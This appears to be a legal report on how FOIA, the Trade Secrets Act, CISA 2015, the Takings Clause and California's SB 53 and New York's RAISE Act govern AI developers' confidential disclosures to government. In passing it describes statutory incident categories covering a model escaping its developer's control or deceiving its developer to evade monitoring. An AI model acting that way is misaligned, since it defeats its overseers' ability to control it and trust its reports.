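The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information is "confidential" at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year. Under a rule that many appeals courts had followed since the 1970s, the department could withhold the figures only if release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm". The trial judge found that release could do some harm, but not enough, and ordered the department to hand the figures over. The Supreme Court reversed because the statute does not mention competitive harm.

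The Court did not decide whether a company needs an assurance of secrecy, since the grocers had one. Trial judges in Washington have treated a missing assurance as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that it is required. An implied assurance can be enough. A company generally loses protection if the agency warned it that the information would become public. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023), which Baker Botts cites, that broad promises of transparency did not destroy an aircraft maker's expectation of secrecy. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 probably amount to at least an implied assurance, but a developer would be safer with a written one.

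The company also has to prove that it keeps the information private. Courts look for limits on internal access, confidentiality agreements and markings on documents, and they want sworn, specific evidence. In 2022 a judge refused to rely on an agency's impression of how an industry treated the information.

Congress had already made withholding harder in 2016 with the foreseeable-harm rule. The rule lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law prohibits release. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes the D.C. Circuit's explanation that Congress thought agencies were overusing exemptions that allow but do not require withholding.

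Courts disagree about what harm an agency must show under Exemption 4. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, while a federal judge in Northern California held that the loss of secrecy is itself the harm. In August 2026 another court let an agency withhold papers that Tyson Foods had submitted to support a climate-friendly label for beef, after finding that release would foreseeably harm the company's competitive position, according to Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The disagreement matters most for an embarrassing test result. In New York the agency would have to connect the result's release to a commercial loss, while in California the developer might need to show only that it had kept the result secret.

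Exemption 4 may not protect the results of tests that officials run themselves, because the government may not have "obtained" those results from a company. In 1969 a federal court in New York held that the exemption did not cover the Veterans Administration's test data on hearing aids, because the agency had used its own staff and equipment and the manufacturers had supplied only the devices. CAISI's tests look similar if a developer supplies a model and government evaluators produce the scores. But in 2004 the Ninth Circuit accepted that federal inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins counted as information obtained from that company. If a court followed the hearing-aid case, Exemption 4 would give a developer's own test results more protection than the results of a government test it had volunteered for.

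### Classified material, other statutes and internal deliberation

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, they may classify scientific and technological matters related to national security if they expect disclosure to damage national security. They may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, so an agency cannot classify a training method just because a rival would profit from it. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. A government test of a model's hacking abilities meets this requirement more easily than a report the developer wrote for its own use. Classification also burdens the developer, because its employees need security clearances to read the findings on their own model.

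Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids release or sets criteria for withholding, and the agency does not have to show that release would cause foreseeable harm. A developer's protection can therefore depend on which agency holds its information. The Defense Production Act protects information that companies supply under it. The Export Control Reform Act protects licence applications and related information, which may include some of what Anthropic gave the Commerce Department to get the June controls lifted. A 2022 law, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, exempts reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies.

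One of the broadest of these statutes is a 1959 law that protects information about the NSA's activities. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit let the agency refuse to confirm or deny that it had communicated with Google after a cyberattack on the company. A report on a frontier model would probably be much safer from a FOIA request at the NSA than at CAISI.

Exemption 5 lets officials discuss a decision frankly before they make it. It covers drafts and advice within and between agencies, but usually not the facts in them. An official's memo on whether to designate a model as a covered frontier model could qualify. The developer's own report generally would not, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that documents from outsiders pursuing their own interests are not internal. The exemption protects the agency's deliberations, so the agency can choose to release them even when the exemption applies.

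### The Trade Secrets Act and the suit to stop release

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. That requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets and many other kinds of confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and they lose their jobs. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act reaches at least as far as FOIA's Exemption 4, so an agency ordinarily may not release information that the exemption covers.

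A company cannot bring a criminal case, however, but it can sue to block a release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler, which sold vehicles to the government, had filed reports on its employment of women and minorities, and it sued when officials decided to release them to FOIA requesters. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler could not sue under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act, but could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. A release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit.

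The Trade Secrets Act does not apply to disclosures that are "authorized by law". Baker Botts warns that new AI transparency rules might authorize disclosure, and notes that other statutes already let agencies publish pesticide formulas and data from transport accidents. Under *Chrysler*, a regulation can authorize disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. The government in that case relied on regulations based on an executive order, and the Court found no adequate basis for them in a statute. A president therefore could not authorize the disclosure of developers' secrets by executive order alone, but Congress could do so by passing a law.

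A company needs advance warning to bring a reverse-FOIA suit in time, because a court can't make information secret again after its release. Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, directs agencies to notify a company before releasing information it has designated as confidential, and to consider its objections. If the company sues, judges normally review the agency's decision on the record the agency compiled, so a developer that sent a vague objection may have little to rely on in court.

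### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This Act encourages companies to share technical warnings about cyberattacks. It protects defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities. Under section 1504 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, agencies must withhold both from the public, and a company that shares a trade secret under the Act keeps its legal rights in it. Officials may use the information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. They may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, although it may inform new rules on cybersecurity.

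The Act also bars lawsuits against companies for sharing information under its terms. A company that shares electronically with the government generally has to use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security to get this protection, with exceptions for follow-up messages and for contact with its own regulator. A developer that emailed details of a flaw to CAISI might therefore lose the protection against lawsuits, even if the details stayed protected from FOIA requests.

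Companies can also exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law, which eases the fear Toner described among developers' lawyers. They may not use the exemption to swap prices or customer lists. It is less clear whether the exemption covers distillation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who heads the industry group Cyber Threat Alliance, argues in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks.

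The Act has depended on short extensions since its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed until 12 November, when Congress renewed it to 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). After another gap of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. This extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). On 2 September 2026, Trump signed a government funding bill (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026) that extended the Act again.

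The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

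Information that a company shares while the Act is in force stays protected after the Act expires, under the U.S. Code's *Effective period* (2019). A company that shares during a lapse gets the Act's protection only if Congress grants it retroactively, as it did in February. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. A lapse is a greater risk for the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. A senior official quoted in Protect Democracy's complaint said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

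### How the exemptions would apply to one report

Suppose a developer sends CAISI a report in November 2026, after getting a written promise of secrecy. The report contains scores from hacking tests, a description of a new training method, details of an unpatched flaw in widely used software, and a list of customers who will get the model early. A rival then requests the report under FOIA.

| Part of the report | Most likely protection | Main uncertainty |
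|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Exemption 4 as confidential commercial information, or Exemption 1 if classified | Whether release would cause the kind of harm the court requires, and who ran the tests |
| Training method | Exemption 4 as a trade secret | Little, unless the developer has already published the method |
| Unpatched flaw | Exemption 3, through the 2015 Act | Whether the developer shared it in accordance with the Act |
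| Customer list | Exemption 4 as confidential commercial information | Which names are already public |

The training method is the easiest part to protect, because it is a secret process for making a product. The flaw is also protected if the developer followed the Act, which was in force that month. If the Act did not apply, the agency would have more trouble withholding the flaw, because a flaw in another company's software may not count as the developer's commercial information. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules, to withhold sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about explosives stored at a naval base. Officials would have to classify the flaw or find another exemption, such as one of those for law enforcement records.

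The customer list is commercially useful in itself, which strengthens the case for protecting it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that contractors' names do not become commercial information merely because releasing them would have commercial consequences. The developer would lose protection for the name of any customer it has already identified in its advertising, and might lose it for the name of a government agency whose contract is public.

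CAISI would black out the exempt passages and release the rest, but the rival might still learn something from what remains. In *Flyers Rights*, the courts allowed the aviation regulator to withhold its own comments because readers could have used them to work out the manufacturer's information.

### Hackers, insiders, Congress and other agencies

FOIA exemptions offer no protection against theft. Federal law requires agencies to secure their computer systems, but it gives a company no general right to compensation when someone steals its files. Several breaches show the scale of the risk:

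- In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people. The stolen data included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.
- In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission later alleged that traders used stolen files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made $4.1 million.
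- In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software. About 18,000 customers received it, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies among the victims.
- In 2023 Chinese hackers got into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organisations, including that of the commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.
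- In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had read emails about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg put the number at about 150,000, over more than a year.

The EDGAR and bank regulator cases most resemble an AI developer's situation, because the thieves took information that companies had to give the government. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly shared less information electronically with the bank regulator after its breach. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary had emails stolen in 2023. In 2024 an intruder reached a federal system that held chemical plants' security assessments.

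These breaches mostly involved unclassified systems. Classified systems are harder to reach from outside, but insiders have taken material from them. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret files home for about two decades before his arrest in 2016. Investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, probably far more than a leading model's weights would fill. That same year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit computers in about 150 countries.

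The Trade Secrets Act covers federal officers and employees and a few other groups, but most contractors are bound mainly by their contracts and by ordinary trade secret law. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers what an official reveals after leaving for a rival developer, because it refers to someone "being" an officer or employee. The official's former agency could still pursue a theft case, but neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act prevents the official from taking the job, and it is hard to prove that a remembered idea influenced later work.

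The law often allows agencies to share information with each other and sometimes requires it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires procedures that automatically send cyber threat indicators from the Homeland Security system to several departments, including Defense, Commerce and the Treasury. Fast sharing helps defenders, but every recipient holds another copy that someone could steal.

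Congress can also obtain the files, because FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from lawmakers. Committees can issue subpoenas, and courts have presumed that committees will handle companies' secrets responsibly. If a member reads a secret aloud in a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from a lawsuit. A developer can ask a committee to keep a document confidential but has little recourse if the committee refuses.

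FOIA also does not limit what an agency does with a company's information. The 2015 Act comes closest, because it bans agencies from using shared indicators to regulate a company. A method of getting around a model's safeguards might count as a security vulnerability, and a developer that reported one under the Act could argue that the Commerce Department may not base an export-control letter on that report. But the Act lets officials use the same facts if they obtain them lawfully in another way, such as through their own tests. It also does not protect ordinary test scores in this way, so a developer that wants to limit their use has to negotiate those limits before it hands over the model.

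## When does forced disclosure take a company's property?

The Trade Secrets Act does not stop a disclosure that Congress has authorised, and it does not apply to state officials. A company challenging a disclosure law must therefore rely on the Constitution. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which also binds the states, requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause helps a developer only if a trade secret is property and forced disclosure can count as taking it.

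### Why a trade secret counts as property

The Constitution does not define property, so courts look to other sources, mainly state law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held for the first time that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law recognises it as property. The justices observed that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt owner's trade secret passes to the bankruptcy trustee.

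The owner loses this property by telling the secret to anyone who has no duty to keep it. The owner loses it even if they can still use the secret, because the Court said the property's economic value lies in the power to exclude rivals.

The government may take a trade secret for almost any public purpose if it pays, so the usual remedy is money rather than a court order against disclosure. Many rules that reduce the value of property are not takings. Courts decide whether a rule is a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. In a few extreme cases, courts skip the weighing and find a "per se" taking, for example when the government permanently occupies land or a rule removes all economic use of it.

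### The three periods in *Monsanto*

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978, Congress amended the law to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consult one company's data when judging a rival's application, and release much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property. The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

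| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided then | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on using or disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A ban on disclosing trade secrets, or using them for a rival without consent, if the company had marked them | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, a right to payment for some later uses, and public access to most safety data | No |

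The deciding factor was Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning what a company could fairly count on, not just hope for, when it committed its money or information. Between 1972 and 1978, Congress explicitly guaranteed secrecy, and Monsanto relied on that guarantee. From October 1978, the company knew the new terms and still submitted data to get its products registered. The Court said such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

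The oldest data were a harder case. The Trade Secrets Act already covered them, but the Court said the Act did not guarantee confidentiality. It reasoned that a company in an industry that had long caused public concern had to expect that the government might one day favour disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, pointing out that the Act carried criminal penalties, while the 1972 guarantee prescribed none unless an official meant to defraud. The older law therefore gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy. She also distinguished an agency's internal use of a secret from its publication, because a company might accept only the first.

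Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the EPA from acting. Monsanto first had to seek payment from rivals through arbitration and could then sue the government for any shortfall.

An AI developer therefore has reason to get an explicit promise of confidentiality before handing anything over. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 resemble the 1972 guarantee, but government lawyers could cite the order's disclaimer of enforceable rights to argue that a developer had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

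### *Philip Morris*: an expectation without a promise

The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) went further than *Monsanto*. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of amount. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be a taking. The companies sued before submitting anything. They had spent millions of dollars on their recipes, which a ranked list of ingredients would have made much easier to copy. Some had tried and failed to copy competitors' products by chemical analysis.

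Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, but Judge Juan Torruella found that the wider legal tradition gave them a reasonable expectation of it. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, and the federal government collected only a combined ingredient list for the whole industry. Texas collected lists for each brand but kept trade secrets in them confidential. Minnesota published only the use of certain harmful substances.

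Torruella thought that the expectation and the financial harm might not be enough on their own. The deciding factor for him was that the law would destroy the secrets entirely for a speculative benefit. He suggested that naming only the dangerous ingredients might protect smokers better, since smokers could miss them in a long list. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought that a reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case. He also saw no good reason to limit per se takings to land. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented because the state might publish only a few harmful ingredients, and the companies could sue if it tried to publish more.

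*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) identifies *Philip Morris* as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The case is weaker support for developers than that suggests, because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. The court also upheld the ban on enforcement partly because Massachusetts had not argued on appeal that the companies should seek money instead.

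### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, it has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, how the company collected and processed it, its type and scale, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law applies to models released as far back as the start of 2022 and has no exemption for trade secrets.

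Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's law requiring disclosure of generative AI training data. It said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI says its secret is its judgement about which datasets to use and how. It argues that publication would be a per se taking because it would wipe out the secret, and that even if it were not, the law would fail the *Penn Central* test. xAI also claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague and forces it to speak.

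On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI could sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that the company had not shown that the summary would reveal any trade secret. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". He left xAI free to return with better evidence. He also declined to block the law temporarily on the speech and vagueness claims.

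AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes this as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. That overstates it, since a judge who refuses a temporary block has not decided whether the law is valid. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

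In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) expects xAI's per se takings claim to fail. A developer can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for that level of detail to be a trade secret. California can also argue that the law is a condition of doing business in the state, and that a company may choose not to do business there.

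The *Penn Central* claim is more conventional, and Hattingh finds arguments on both sides. The summaries could help people judge a model's biases, or whether its test scores are inflated because the test questions were in its training data. They could also help outsiders assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material online to corrupt models trained on it. But Musser notes that information about how a company collects data can help an attacker target the poisoning. Hattingh concedes that confidential disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the public interest.

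xAI's best argument concerns timing. The company launched in 2023, before California passed the law, and made some of its choices about data when no statute required it to reveal them. Hattingh accepts that the voluntary-exchange argument is considerably weaker for past models, because a company cannot now decide not to have released them. *Philip Morris* helps xAI too, since it shows that an expectation can exist without an official promise. Hattingh replies that there was no tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, and that a company entering such a new field should have expected regulation.

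That reply is persuasive for a summary but would be less persuasive for a recipe, because courts have protected secret processes for well over a century. xAI's main difficulty is still evidence, since it would have to identify a particular secret, perhaps in a sealed filing, and explain how the required summary would expose it.

### What the Ninth Circuit has already decided

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, considered a similar law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to explain large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, PhRMA, but the agency had never published one.

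PhRMA argued that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. The court analyzed the claim as a regulatory taking rather than a per se one, and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported it. This approach makes xAI's per se argument harder to make. The rest of the ruling is less damaging to xAI because PhRMA challenged the Oregon law in all its applications, while xAI challenges AB 2013 as it applies to xAI. Oregon's law also lets officials withhold trade secrets, unlike California's.

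PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review the case and decide, among other questions, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*). The justices were still considering the request in late June 2026 (Serebrov, 2026, *SCOTUS considers PhRMA challenge to trade secret disclosures*).

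### The free speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a company to disclose plain facts about its product. They apply a stricter "intermediate" test to other commercial speech, and their strictest test when a law compels political or ideological statements. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit held that the reports Oregon required were commercial speech and that the law passed the intermediate test. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this point, arguing that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and that the requirement failed the strictest test.

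A list of data sources resembles a list of prices, so xAI's speech claim looks weak under *Stolfi*. A rule that made a developer explain why it considers a dangerous model safe enough to release would be closer to what troubled Bea. The Ninth Circuit also does not always favour disclosure laws. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

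Keeping a report confidential does not fully resolve the speech objection. PhRMA's takings claim concerned publication, but its speech claim challenged the duty to report to the state. A developer could make the same speech claim about a report that only officials would read.

### Three ways to require the same secret

Recall the hypothetical developer whose report described a new training method in two sentences. Suppose a legislature wants that method.

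Publication would be the most exposed to a takings claim. The method is a specific process, so the developer would not have xAI's difficulty identifying a secret, and publication would destroy that secret completely. The government would also struggle to explain why the public needs the method when an agency could read it in confidence. Under *Philip Morris*, a developer that had invented the method before the law passed would have a strong case.

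The remedy would probably still be compensation, which could be very expensive if the method is valuable. Musser recommends that legislatures let companies claim compensation, for example through arbitration, because a court would then be less likely to strike down the whole statute. He adds that governments have more freedom in emergencies to act without paying, and that states have traditionally had more leeway to protect public health. Whether those principles cover AI is untested.

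**Confidential reporting** would be the least likely to be a taking, because the developer could still keep rivals from using the method. Tobacco companies complied with the Texas law for years without challenging it. A taking could still occur if the agency later published the method or used it to help a competitor. An explicit promise of secrecy would then strengthen the developer's claim, as it did for Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. Theft by a foreign spy would probably not be a taking, since the government would not have appropriated anything.

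**Reporting as the condition of a benefit** falls between the two if the government may later publish the method. *Monsanto* supports such a condition if the developer knows the terms and gets something valuable in return. A safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal liability if it follows certain rules, fits this well because a developer could refuse the protection and keep selling its model.

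A compulsory licence is riskier for the government. Torruella held that permission to sell a lawful product was not a valuable enough benefit to justify taking tobacco companies' secrets. That is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, since pesticide makers could not sell without registration either. He distinguished the case partly because registration brought extra benefits, including years of exclusive use. The Supreme Court distinguished it differently in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), refusing to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit and contrasting raisins with dangerous pesticides. Whether a licence could require a developer to give up its secrets may therefore depend on whether judges consider frontier models dangerous in the way pesticides are. Limiting the licence condition to confidential reporting would avoid most of the problem.

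### Do early exemptions tie legislators' hands?

State transparency laws for frontier developers, unlike AB 2013, let companies redact trade secrets. Hattingh warned in 2025 that an unlimited exemption could make later reform harder. Developers would invest expecting even safety-critical secrets to stay private. If a legislature then required publication, they could argue that the old law had made that expectation reasonable. Hattingh proposes limiting the exemption from the start, so that a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk.

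*Monsanto* gives this argument some support, since the 1972 guarantee continued to protect data after Congress changed the law. But Monsanto had already given the EPA those data in reliance on the guarantee, whereas a developer that redacts a document has not handed over the redacted part. The exemption only allows the developer to withhold information now, which is weaker than a promise of future protection. In Selya's view, ordinary trade secret law already creates the expectation before any submission, so the exemption would add little.

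*Monsanto* also supports the reply that a clear warning prevents the problem. Companies that submitted data after Congress announced new terms in 1978 could not claim that those terms took their property. In *Stolfi*, Bea agreed with his colleagues on the takings claim because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. Musser suggests that legislators who require submissions to the government should avoid promising permanent secrecy.

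Legal scholars disagree about whether a government can defeat a takings claim by warning companies that it may disclose their information. Some think a company has no takings claim over information it submits without a promise of confidentiality. Others argue that a government cannot make a company give up its property rights as a condition of a licence, however clearly it announces the terms. Judge Torruella was also unwilling to let Massachusetts escape the Takings Clause simply by passing a law that announced the disclosure. A warning is therefore most likely to defeat a claim when the company develops or submits the information after receiving the warning and gets a real benefit in return.

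Hattingh's concern justifies adding a warning to a new statute, because a one-sentence warning is easy to include and may prevent years of litigation. It is a weaker reason to think that it is too late for legislators who left one out. They can still change the terms for future models, as Congress did for pesticides. Training methods also become outdated quickly, so secrets developed under the old rules would lose much of their value within a few years.

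## What may developers withhold under California and New York law?

California and New York both require frontier developers to publish some safety information and to send other information to a state office in confidence. Developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages from what they publish. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes in *Regulating the Frontier*. Congress could still override all three laws.

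Under both laws, officials do not automatically see what a developer redacts, because the developer keeps the unredacted text in its own files and does not have to send the state a copy.

### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the March amendments, uses the same thresholds for models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

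Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
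- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from its internal use of its models. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

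Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

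Developers have a lot of freedom over how much detail to give. In California, a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law requires developers to disclose full test results, training methods or the amount of compute. A company can therefore protect many of its secrets by leaving them out, without having to redact or explain anything.

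### What developers may redact

Both laws let a developer redact a published document as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

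In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's model broke into a simulated network in seven out of ten attempts. The model's training run is above the threshold. If the developer is a large developer and releases the model, it has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and the results. It could probably report that the model succeeded in most attempts without giving the exact rate. It does not have to mention the new training method.

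Suppose the developer also redacts a finding that its monitoring system missed three attacks. It could explain that it has withheld details of a weakness that engineers are still repairing, which would tell readers that a weakness exists. But a note that said only "cybersecurity information" might also be enough, because neither law sets a standard for a good justification. Neither law expressly requires the developer to restore the finding once engineers have fixed the weakness.

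However, the developer could not claim that its monitoring had caught every attack. Both laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In New York they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

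This requirement covers internal models that President Trump's executive order may not cover. But the state will receive only the company's own summary, not the test records behind it. The right to redact applies to documents that developers publish, so a company has no express right to redact a confidential summary, though it has little need to because it decides what the summary includes.

Every frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents", which both laws define as any of the following:

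- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

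The incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A company can usually provide this information without revealing a trade secret. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is oddly narrow on stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally have no duty to tell either state. Yet this is one of the events a national security agency would most want to know about, and disclosing the fact of the theft would tell competitors almost nothing useful.

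Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. This protection is simpler than FOIA's Exemption 4 because officials do not have to show that each item is confidential. California also exempts the summaries on internal use. New York's legislature evidently meant to do the same, but its exemption refers to section 1421, while the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a requester could argue otherwise.

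California's attorney general or emergency office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to any other government body, and may choose whether to consider those risks. State exemptions do not bind federal agencies, so CAISI could withhold a report it received from New York only under one of FOIA's own exemptions.

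### The two laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same |
| Duties when redacting | Describe and justify the redaction where possible, and keep the full text for five years | The same |
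| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred |
| Onward sharing | Incident and employee reports, after strongly considering the risks | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, at the office's discretion |
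| Anonymised annual report on incidents | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes |

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large developers. A smaller developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under either law for failing to do so. It also doesn't have to give the state a framework or summaries on internal use. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, would probably count as a smaller developer no matter how much compute it used.

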